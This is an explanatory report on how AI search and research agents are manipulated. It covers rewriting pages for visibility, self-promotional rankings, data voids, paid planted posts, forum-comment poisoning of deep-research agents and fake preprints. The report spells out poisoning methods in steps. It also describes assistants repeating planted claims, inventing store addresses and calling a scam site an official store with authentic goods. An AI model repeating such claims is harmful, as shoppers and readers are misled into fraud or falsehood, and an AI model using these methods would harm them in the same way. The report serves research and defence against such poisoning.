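They collected 10,000 queries and the text of the top five Google results for each. For each test query, a language model rewrote one randomly chosen page in nine ways. GPT-3.5-turbo then answered the query from the five pages, using either the original version of the chosen page or one of the rewrites.

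To measure a page's visibility, they counted the words in the sentences that cited it and gave early sentences more weight:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / total words in the answer

The sum includes only the sentences that cite the page, and if a sentence cites several pages, its word count is divided among them. In an answer of five equally long sentences, the first counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. Aggarwal and colleagues then scaled the scores so that those for the pages behind each answer added up to 100. With five pages, an average page would score about 20.

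| Change to the page | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19.3 | |
| **Added quotations** | 27.2 | +41% |
| **Added statistics** | 25.2 | +31% |
| **More fluent wording** | 24.7 | +28% |
| **Added references to sources** | 24.6 | +27% |
| **More technical terms** | 22.7 | +18% |
| **Simpler language** | 22.0 | +14% |
| **More authoritative tone** | 21.3 | +10% |
| **More unusual words** | 20.5 | +6% |
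| **More keywords from the query** | 17.7 | −8% |

The best result is the source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%", which marketers now repeat widely. The figure means that a page already given to the model got a larger share of the answer. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) stresses that it does not mean 40% more readers or a 40% better chance of the system finding the page. The original researchers also tried the method on Perplexity, where the best changes raised the two main measures by 22% and 37%. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them on the web either.

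The test did not require the added material to be true. In one example, for a query about whether robots should replace humans at work, the rewrite added the words "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page, and the page's visibility rose by 66%. In another, the rewrite attributed a figure about Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and visibility rose by 132%. If a language model makes up a statistic while rewriting a page, and an AI search system then repeats it with a link, the made-up statistic becomes a retrieved-but-wrong answer.

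When the researchers also added references to all five pages at once, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility on average, while the top page lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcome this as a chance for small websites to compete with large companies. It is good news only if the fifth page deserved to rank higher. Google may have ranked it low because it was small or because it was bad, and adding references helps it either way.

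### What later tests found

Later results are mixed. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same rewriting methods on more than 1,900 queries, including requests for retail products, video games and books. In the product tests, a model typically read ten descriptions and recommended the best five. The study measured whether a rewritten description moved up the order in which the model cited its sources. Most methods had little or no effect. Moving the page higher in the search results that the model read, as ordinary SEO aims to do, helped much more. As more sellers adopted a method, the average gain shrank, because one product can move up only if another moves down.

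Two other studies had more success with methods learned from data. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 conversational product queries with Amazon listings and tried fifteen hand-written rewriting strategies. A program that searched for better rewriting instructions beat all fifteen by a wide margin. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) derived rules from tens of thousands of choices made by AI search systems. Rewriting pages to follow these rules raised visibility measures by 36% on average without making the answers less useful.

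Martinez argues that Aggarwal's and Puerto's teams appear to contradict each other partly because they measured different things. A page can take up more of an answer without being cited any earlier. The survey concludes that rewriting can change how a model uses a page it has already retrieved, but none of the 45 studies showed a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether systems find the page or on what readers do next. Rewriting a page to earn citations can also make it harder to retrieve. Publishing a page that already matches the question, such as a "best X" list, addresses retrieval directly.

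### How often AI search cites self-promotional rankings

Nearly all the figures on this come from companies that sell marketing services or software. They profit when other companies worry about AI answers, whether a study finds that self-promotion works or backfires. Their data are still useful, but each study counts something different.

Allsopp, who heads marketing strategy and research at Ahrefs, a seller of SEO tools, gave ChatGPT 750 prompts asking for the best software, products or marketing agencies. Blog-style "best X" lists, by third parties as well as sellers, made up 43.8% of the source links, more than any other type of page. Brands that ChatGPT recommended also tended to appear near the top of the lists it had used, though this is partly because short lists have no low positions. Allsopp also found that 35% of a sample of cited lists were on websites with few good links from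 other sites. Many of those websites were apparently built only to collect links or citations.

*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) counted the self-promotional lists separately. Wells works for Peec AI, which sells AI search analytics to marketing teams. The study covered 232,000 citations of lists on six platforms from December 2025 to February 2026, all in answers to prompts about software. About 11% of these citations went to lists in which the publisher recommended its own product. The rate was 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. Wells describes the 11% as a share of all AI search citations, but the share of all citations must be lower because the study collected only citations of lists.

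Wells identified these lists by matching the website's name with a product in the list. This method counts lists in which a company ranks itself seventh, and misses lists that a company publishes on a site with another name. One website may explain much of ChatGPT's low rate. Zapier, an automation software company that publishes many software lists, accounted for about 1% of sources on ChatGPT and about 8% on the other two platforms. That difference is roughly as large as the gap between ChatGPT's rate and theirs, though not every Zapier list recommends Zapier.

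Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, examined 2 million ChatGPT citations and treated any address containing "best" or "top" as a list.

| | What was counted | Result | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allsopp** | Source links for 750 ChatGPT prompts asking for recommendations | 43.8% were "best" lists of any kind | Ahrefs sells SEO tools |
| **Seer Interactive** | 2 million ChatGPT citations across 16 industries | 16.6% were lists of any kind | Sells marketing services |
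| **Wells** | 232,000 citations of software lists on six platforms | About 11% were self-promotional | Peec AI sells AI search analytics |

The first two figures differ mainly because every prompt in Allsopp's study asked for a recommendation, while Seer's prompts covered other questions too. Allsopp's 34% of software prompts is also compatible with Wells's 3.6% for ChatGPT, because many answers can draw on at least one seller's ranking of itself even when such rankings are a small share of citations. Allsopp collected 26,283 source links, about 35 per prompt, and about 15 of those 35 were lists. If one prompt in three produced one self-promotional list, such lists would make up about 2% of all the lists cited.

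The studies also disagree about the trend. Seer reported that ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30% from December to January, and read this as the start of a shift away from such pages. But ChatGPT's total citations fell by 23% over the same month, so the share that went to lists fell only from 17.2% to 15.5%. It then rose to 16.7% in the incomplete February data. Google's AI Overviews showed no such fall on the same prompts. Wells found no sustained decline in self-promotional lists on any platform.

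### Cited but not recommended

An AI search system cites a page when it links to it, and recommends a brand when its answer names that brand as a good choice. Ray's study suggests that Google often cites a company's page without recommending the company, so a citation does not necessarily win a customer.

Ray chose 100 questions about the best business software and collected Google's AI Overviews for them on 15 April, 15 May and 8 June 2026. Eighty of the questions produced an overview. These overviews cited self-promotional lists 323 times, and in 224 cases (69%) the answer did not recommend the company that had written the list. For "best help desk software", the overview cited a list in which Pylon ranks itself first, but the link appeared beside a recommendation of its competitor Help Scout. The overview's top three recommendations, Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, were all in Pylon's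 list, but it did not recommend Pylon. It also cited a self-promotional list by Crisp without recommending Crisp.

Ray believes that Google deliberately changed how it treats these lists. The published figures can't confirm this, because they combine the three dates and include nothing from before April. A simpler process could produce the same result. If five small companies each publish a list with their own product first and Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout below it, each small company has one mention and each of the three leaders has five. A model that summarises the five pages will tend to recommend the leaders, even if it can't recognise self-promotion.

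This would also fit Ray's observation that the recommended brands usually had far more links and mentions elsewhere on the web. There were exceptions, such as Paylocity, a human resources software company that had plenty of links but was left out.

*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) tested the tactic directly. Makosiewicz also works for Ahrefs, which published 34 self-promotional pages on five websites. Some promoted the company's new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, and others an Ahrefs software tool. The study followed 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between February and May 2026.

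The new conference benefited most. After the pages went up, it appeared in 72 combinations of question and assistant where it had been absent before, and 82% of these new mentions were in answers that cited one of the pages. For the established Ahrefs brand, the figure was 6%, because the assistants had many other sources on it. On one question, the share of Copilot's answers that named the conference rose from almost nothing to 39% in March and 65% in May, but ChatGPT never named it.

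Even so, 43% of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference did not mention the conference. Among answers that cited a page about the Ahrefs tool, only 11% did not mention Ahrefs. The 11% figure is slightly too low, because any appearance of the name "Ahrefs" counted, even if the answer didn't mention the tool. Makosiewicz also tracked pages that an assistant had retrieved but not cited. When one of these pages promoted the conference, 74% of the answers left the conference out.

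The gains were unstable. About a quarter of the citations appeared only once for a given question and assistant. A page was typically cited on only one day in three between its first and last citation. The conference also did much better in the category it clearly fit, appearing in 66% of answers about the best SEO conferences, compared with 16% of those about the best marketing conferences.

The experiment had no similar conference without such pages for comparison, so ordinary publicity could explain some of the rise. It also involved only one new brand, and Ahrefs measured everything with a product that the article advertises. Ray's data came from the same product, so the two studies are not fully independent. Still, the result is plausible, because one self-written page can matter a great deal when a model has little other information. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?*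 (2026) mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend a deodorant brand that did not exist.

If an AI overview cites a seller's list without recommending that seller, the marketing has failed, but the buyer is only partly protected. An overview that recommends Zendesk and links to Pylon's list still uses a competitor's marketing as evidence about Zendesk. Pylon chose which rivals to include and could have left out the one most like itself. And if a dozen sellers copy the same few famous names into their lists, the repetition is little evidence that anyone tested those products.

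### Google's spam policy

In December 2025, Allsopp concluded that software companies and agencies should publish self-promotional lists, because there appeared to be "no downside" in search rankings or AI citations. Around 20 January 2026, dozens of websites that published such lists began to lose visitors from Google. Ray examined more than 40 of them, including some clients, and found particularly large losses in the sections containing the lists. But most of these sites had also published large numbers of AI-written articles or other pages aimed at search engines, and some had hundreds or thousands of self-promotional lists. The losses therefore don't show that Google penalises a company for one such list.

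On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policies for web search. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old text defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly". The new text adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Schwartz calls this a clarification of existing rules. Search Engine Land, which published the article, belongs to Semrush, another seller of SEO tools.

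Google's spam policy prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The policy does not name self-promotional rankings as a type of spam, but a company with a thousand lists that all put it first would be an obvious candidate, while one honest comparison page, clearly labelled as the company's own, probably would not. Google enforces the policy through automated systems and human reviewers, and sites that violate it may rank lower or disappear from its results.

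There is no good evidence yet that the new wording has had an effect. The January losses came before it. Ray reports that they accelerated in May during a broad update to Google's ranking system, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from the update's. One of Ray's three sets of overviews dates from the day of the policy change and another from 24 days later. Comparing them might have helped, but Ray published only the combined figure.

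Google has also begun to add warnings to some answers. When Ray asked for the "real best SEO experts", the AI Overview included a warning that the industry was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". Unlike a general disclaimer, this warning identifies a problem with a particular kind of source. It would be more useful if it also showed which linked pages came from the people the Overview recommended.

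### Shopping answers that show risky stores

A self-promotional ranking usually leads to a real product, even if a better one exists, but some shopping answers lead to a store that may take the buyer's money and send a counterfeit or nothing. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the questions included where to buy a brand online, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were.

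*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of 6,795 answers included a risky site. The share was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Podqi counted shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses, even where the assistant warned against them. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without a warning and 9% advised against it. Roughly one in twenty of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included one.

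Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about international delivery and regional stores, at 16%. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. A famous brand has many pages that point to its real store, while a small brand's regional site may be hard to find or may not exist, so an impostor has less competition.

The test has limits similar to those of the marketing studies. Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it gains from alarming results. It also wrote the questions, and the answers don't show how many real shoppers clicked a link or lost money. The risky share fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, but both took place in September, too close together to establish a trend. Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve their protections.

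Both kinds of error appear in the results. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. In others, the assistants made up regional sites for brands that had none. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* suggests that the balance between these errors may be changing. Netcraft, a security company that also sells protection to brands, found in 2025 that wrong addresses in AI answers were mostly unregistered or unused ones that the models had invented. When it ran nearly 3,000 queries in June 2026, the wrong links included live sites controlled by attackers. An invented address can also become a wrong source, because anyone can register it and open a fake store there.

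## Planted pages: from a hot-dog hoax to a $14 campaign

Like fake stores, other kinds of false pages do best where they have little competition. A data void is a question on which the web has little or no reliable material, so the answer depends on a few pages. That answer can be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive anyone, and people who do want to deceive can exploit the void.

### Glue and rocks

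In May 2024, Google answered a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza" by recommending "about 1/8 cup" of glue. Digital Trends traced the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

Google argued in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that overviews generally don't make things up the way other language models do. It said they go wrong because they misread a query or the language on a page, or because little good information is available. Google's example of the last problem was "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically no one had searched for this before the answer became famous, and few websites had addressed it seriously. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the question, and the overview linked to that page, one of the only ones on the topic.

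The glue answer fits the definition of a data void less well, because there is plenty of sensible advice online about cheese sliding off pizza. Google described the source as "sarcastic or troll-y content" from a forum and did not call the question a data void. A data void makes it easier for a bad page to shape the answer, but AI search can also use a bad page when good ones are available.

Google responded by limiting its use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice. But 9to5Google later found that AI Overviews were using news articles about the original error to recommend glue on pizza.

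### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain deliberately filled a data void. He spent about 20 minutes writing a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. The page ranked him first and claimed he ate 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the page almost word for word within 24 hours, and ChatGPT also repeated the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, although Gizmodo notes that it may have been slower to pick up the page.

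Germain also published a page about invented traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for them during the conversation. The AI Overview described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops and an officer in Miami who kept three spinning at once.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first in a later contest, but the AI system she tested still named Germain as champion. By then, there were other pages on the subject, including several blog posts and a BBC article in which Germain described the hoax. Germain thinks these pages helped his claim, even though his article explained that it was false.

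When Gizmodo tried the question, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions and, when pressed for real information, labeled Germain's title misinformation.

Germain gave examples of the same weakness in answers to commercial questions. One AI answer repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects", and answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on the clinics' press releases. But he overstated one statistic when he told Scientific American that, in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cites a list in which a company ranks itself first. The number closely matches Allsopp's 43.8%, which covers all "best" lists, including those by third parties.

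### False stories against an official denial

Germain's page had no competition at first. Two months earlier, *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) had tested what happens when false pages compete with an official one. Makosiewicz invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and used an AI tool to build its website in about an hour. Eight AI products, including two versions of ChatGPT, then answered 56 questions about the company, many of which contained a false assumption, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

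In the first round, the company's website was the only page about Xarumei, so any details beyond it were fabricated. Microsoft's Copilot gave reasons why everyone was praising the paperweights, although no one was praising them. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. The two ChatGPT versions answered 53 or 54 questions acceptably. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often declined to treat the company as real.

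Makosiewicz then added a page of official answers and denials to the company's website and published three false accounts elsewhere. They were a blog post, a Reddit question-and-answer session with a supposed insider, and an "investigation" on the publishing site Medium. The Medium piece exposed some of the blog's inventions and then added a made-up founder and a workshop in Portland.

Gemini and AI Mode now described the company as real and repeated the Medium story, as did Perplexity, Grok and Copilot. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted falsehoods in 37% to 39% of their answers. The ChatGPT versions did so in under 7% of theirs and cited the official page in 84%. Claude said throughout that the company did not exist, but it seems never to have used any of the pages, so its result is weak evidence of how well it judges sources.

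Gemini's reversal shows why the two kinds of error need separate tests. Its answers were cautious when it had no source to rely on, which protected against fabrication, but they were no longer cautious once it found a detailed false source.

Makosiewicz concluded that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false". PPC Land reports that Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal disputed this, arguing that the experiment was not really about truth and lies. His objection has some merit. On its official page, Xarumei declined to give production figures, while the false pages supplied them, so a model could answer a question about output only from the false pages. A model also had no way to tell that the company was the honest party, since real companies sometimes deny things that are true and investigations expose them. The test shows that a convincing investigation can outweigh a company's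 denial. This is often the right outcome, but when the investigation is fake, a small company with few other pages about it would have trouble correcting the answer.

### Which sites AI search cites, and who can post on them

Each of these tests involved one or two invented subjects. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied the problem more systematically, starting with which websites AI search relies on. In March 2026, they put 120 questions about products, technical matters, news and opinions to ten platforms: ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese systems. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

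The citations were concentrated on a few sites, much more so on some platforms than others. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu. Some platforms also cited their owners' sites more than other platforms did. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, almost 14 times their share on the other platforms. ByteDance's sites did about as well on its chatbot, Doubao.

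On average, about eight of each platform's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from the public. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 such sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting, and 18 either reviewed posts within minutes or showed no sign of reviewing them. Reddit was one of the harder sites to post on, because new accounts need a record of contributions that other users approved of, and its communities are strict about deleting posts.

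A site that anyone can post on may still contain excellent pages, and the researchers did not assess whether the cited pages were accurate. They are concerned that the people who run the site decide who may publish, while a separate company decides which pages to present as evidence. Moderators check posts against the site's rules, which may not require posts to be true.

### An invented protocol and a real debate

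In April, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine sites, covering three subjects. The first was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for improving spacecraft fuel tanks, and the second was an invented split keyboard. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. To this debate, the articles added an invented report claiming that AI already did 91.3% of junior developers' tasks.

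Each article contained made-up names and figures that had not appeared in AI answers or web searches before, so the researchers could attribute any later appearances to their own posts. They asked all ten platforms the same set of questions every day for a week.

| | Platforms that cited the posts | Later answers that cited them | Later answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented protocol** | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
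| **Invented keyboard** | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| **Real debate about programmers** | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The two right-hand columns count only platforms that cited the posts, and only from the day they first did so. Across all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a planted detail.

A citation often had no visible effect on the answer's text. Perplexity cited the articles about the protocol in 37% of its later answers but never repeated a planted detail, while Doubao repeated a planted detail in 66% of its later answers.

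Existing material about a subject seems to protect considerably against planted pages. If the 1,004 answers were spread about evenly over the three subjects, roughly 39% of answers about the protocol cited a planted article, compared with about 5% of those about programmers. Only three answers about programmers, or about 1%, contained a planted detail. The researchers caution that the subjects differed in other ways, including the kind of question asked, so they can't attribute the whole difference to competition from other pages. The keyboard results support that caution, because planted details about it rarely appeared in answers even though nobody had written about it before.

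To check that the protocol had not worked by luck, the researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a television show, a snack shop and a theme park. They published three posts about each. Nine of the ten subjects drew at least one citation within a week, each on three to eight platforms. The tenth, a scented storage box, drew none, apparently because the AI systems misread its name. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited a planted post and 29% contained a planted detail. With only ten subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 60% to 98%.

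Deleting the pages did not immediately remove them from the answers. The researchers took down the original 27 articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol when the test ended four days later. A reader who followed one of those links would no longer find the article.

### Why Germain's website worked and another did not

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of publishing site mattered. They wrote pairs of matched articles about five little-known travel destinations, placing one article in each pair on a site that AI search often cited and the other on a site that it rarely or never cited. The frequently cited site produced the first citation or planted detail in all five pairs. The other sites needed at least 20 posts to produce any result, and even 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations from any platform within a week.

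Germain needed only one page on his own site, most likely because no other page answered his question. The researchers' destinations were real places, so other pages about them could exist, and the researchers had also placed a competing article on a favoured site. A search system could therefore answer without using the WordPress site. Germain's site may also have had a better reputation with search engines because it belonged to a working journalist, but neither test measured this.

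The other cases fit this explanation. Notopoulos failed when pages about Germain already existed. Xarumei's website was in Google's index for a couple of weeks, yet Gemini and AI Mode often didn't treat the company as real until posts about it appeared on sites such as Reddit and Medium. An obscure website can determine the answer when no other site addresses the question, but it is much less likely to do so when better-known sites have relevant pages to cite.

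Publishing more articles produced more citations, but fewer per article. When the researchers placed one article about an invented subject on Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing site, the ten platforms cited it 24 times. With 20 articles, the total was 128, or about six citations per article. The researchers used a different invented subject for each quantity, so differences between subjects may account for some of the drop per article.

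### Thirteen posts for $14

The researchers wrote and posted those articles themselves. To see whether they could buy the same result, they looked at 13 companies that sell GEO services. The English-language companies' cheapest advertised packages ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month, and the Chinese companies' from $280 a year to $1,130 a month. The researchers then paid one company $14 to promote "PedoSAT", a made-up imaging technique.

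The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, the company had delivered 13 public posts on five Chinese websites, at about $1.08 per post. At 19:44, an hour after delivery and 88 minutes after payment, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu in an answer that contained planted details.

The posts came from established accounts that had previously published about unrelated products. A moderator who saw one of them would have had little reason to connect it with the other 12. The researchers did not control the accounts, so they later had to ask the company and the websites to delete the posts.

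One purchase can't establish how often such campaigns succeed, and the researchers present it only as proof that the whole chain exists. The $14 bought one citation on one platform, about a subject with no other pages, so it doesn't show that a customer could buy an answer to any question.

Liu and colleagues state similar limits for the rest of their work. They do not claim that anyone can reliably control arbitrary answers or recommendations, and they offer no rule for predicting how many citations a given number of posts will produce. They chose the 120 questions themselves because the platforms keep real searches private. The percentages come from one period in March and April 2026 and may change as the platforms do. To avoid harm, they also excluded health, finance and politics, where a planted answer could do the most damage. They reported their findings to all ten platforms, and six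 acknowledged them.

### Thirteen words in a forum thread

Someone can plant a claim without creating a new page, by adding a comment to a page that AI systems already use. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Cornell Tech researchers Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report from the results.

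Zhang and colleagues found that differently worded questions on one topic often led back to the same few forum threads and videos, so running many searches may not protect against a single bad page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group.

They chose 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. For each topic, they picked the public discussion or video page that an agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious. Their software inserted the words into the short preview that the search engine returned, so the agent read them as part of the page even though nothing had been posted online.

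| Agent | Altered text reached the agent | Report then named the fictitious product | Named in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **STORM** | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| **Co-STORM** | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| **OmniThink** | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as a share of the generated reports, but those figures cover only reports for which the altered text had reached the agent. Across all reports, the rate was 22% to 37%.

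In one example, the agent called a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread. The rest of the report was about real restaurants, which would make the fake one harder to notice.

Planted text worked well for fictitious roadside assistance companies but badly for fictitious cryptocurrencies, perhaps because the models are more sceptical of an unknown currency. For weight-loss supplements, the altered text never reached any agent. Hardly any forum pages recurred in those searches, which the researchers take as a sign that health authorities and similar sites dominated the results. This is further evidence that established material can keep a planted claim out, here by keeping the forum page out of the search results rather than by helping the model reject the claim.

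The agent was more vulnerable on questions about less established supplements. The researchers collected 460 Reddit questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them, and planted a recommendation for a compound that does not exist. The agent's report named the fake compound in 46 cases (10%).

Real search engines might not show the planted words in their previews, so the researchers also gave the agents full Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The reports still named the fictitious product in 30% to 53% of the cases where the thread reached the agent, although the added text made up less than 4% of what the agent had retrieved.

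All three agents are open research systems, and the researchers ran them with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They could not test commercial products without posting false comments on the live web, which they considered unethical. The products' citations suggest their exposure differs greatly. About 12% of the links in Gemini Deep Research's reports went to sites with user-generated content, compared with 3 of 748 links in OpenAI's.

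Blocking such sites altogether stopped the attack but also removed real users' accounts of their experience. One agent then used about 10 pages per question, down from 12 or 13. Another model's quality score for the agent's reports barely fell, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures what first-hand accounts add. A filter for unnatural text would have been more likely to remove real posts than planted ones, because the planted sentences read more smoothly than ordinary forum posts.

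The simulation also leaves out moderators, who might delete a planted comment before any search engine finds it. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that the company had 20 years of experience removing manipulated content. But a one-sentence restaurant recommendation gives a moderator little evidence of manipulation, since real users write those too. The moderator of a forum about biological self-experimentation told 404 Media about a subtler attempt. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app, waited for replies, and then edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers were responsible.

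### The wristband that Chinese chatbots recommended

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed a mass audience the trade in planted pages on 15 March 2026, in its annual consumer-rights programme. For the programme, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that software sold for GEO spread more than a dozen promotional articles about the wristband, and that two AI models recommended it within hours. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the recommendations took days. The timeline from China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, fits both accounts, because one chatbot recommended the wristband soon after the articles appeared and several did three days later.

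Providers sold such services openly. China Media Project gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year, and guaranteed a place in the top three recommendations on any AI platform. The guarantee is a sales claim, but The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) mentions a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and appeared at the top of several assistants' recommendations during that period.

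ByteDance responded that such systems did not affect Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model. The Fudan tests the following month do not support ByteDance's claim, because Doubao cited the invented protocol on the first day and repeated its planted details more often than any other platform. Alibaba's statement may be true, but a model that reasons well from a false page can still recommend a product that does not exist. Qwen cited the posts about the invented keyboard in 57% of its answers after first finding them.

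Most chatbots corrected the Apollo-9 answer after the broadcast, though some users still received the recommendation a day later. The trade continued, and in June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that providers had adopted milder descriptions, such as "source management", and that the exposure had made more businesses aware of the service. By then, China's internet regulator had made planting false data a target of an enforcement campaign.

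The newspaper also quotes an advertising association official as saying that DeepSeek ranks government websites, companies' registered official sites and central state media highest, and treats accounts without a news licence as high-risk. This may explain why DeepSeek cited none of the planted posts in the Fudan team's main test or its ten-subject replication. The ranking also favours the government's own claims, which is a serious drawback on political questions.

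### Do the tests use questions that nobody asks?

In 2024, Google defended its strangest overviews by saying they answered questions people rarely ask. The same objection applies to the hot-dog test, since Gizmodo found that search interest in the subject was flat. It also applies to the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which nobody had asked about because it did not exist.

The objection is right about the numbers. Researchers invent subjects so they can trace a claim to their own posts, but a false page on an invented subject faces none of the usual competition. The 63% citation rate for the protocol therefore doesn't measure how often AI search repeats planted claims on familiar subjects. The roughly 5% for the debate about programmers is a better guide, but it comes from only one question, on which people could reasonably disagree.

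Ordinary questions can also turn up planted information. When people asked Chinese chatbots to recommend a smart wristband, the fake product appeared among the answers. CCTV did not publish how many times it asked or how often the wristband failed to appear, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often. The Cornell Tech questions about restaurants and subscriptions were also ordinary, but the planted comments were simulated.

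Rare questions also matter collectively. Few people ask about any particular small company, new product or local clinic, but there are many of them. People tend to look them up when they know little about them, and most of the information about them online may be their own publicity.

A ProPublica reporter came across such a case outside any experiment. Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals is a registered company, but everything on its website appears to be fictional, including its history and job advertisements. When the reporter searched for an award the company claimed to have won, Google's AI Overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients" and praised its "rapid expansion". Someone deciding whether to do business with the company might search for that award, though hardly anyone else will.

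## An invented disease: why looking authoritative is no longer good evidence

Readers tend to trust a scientific paper more than a forum comment or a company's website. In early 2024, Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, used two fake papers to introduce a disease that doesn't exist. "Bixonimania" supposedly turns people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Within weeks, several chatbots were describing it to users, and in November a medical journal published a study that mentioned it. The journal Nature first reported the story in April 2026.

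### Clues in the fake papers

Osmanović Thunström wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in AI answers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she invented a university because universities rank highly as sources, and an author because people count for more than companies. According to La Nación (2026), she chose a name ending in "mania", a psychiatric term, so that any doctor would see it could not be an eye condition. Her team mentioned the disease in two blog posts, then uploaded the papers to Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed.

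The first paper, credited to the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), reached the server on 15 April 2024. According to Osmanović Thunström, the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser". The server approved the paper on 25 April and put it online the next day, with a permanent identifier and ready-made citations like those of a genuine preprint.

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) states that the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that a computer model can detect it with 92% accuracy. It calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for her lab on the USS Enterprise. The other paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May and reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", sorted into skin types such as Q and Z. The real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to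 VI.

Other problems are harder to spot. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. In the trial, the two supposedly random groups differed at the start, rating the pinkness of their eyelids at 7 and 4 out of 10.

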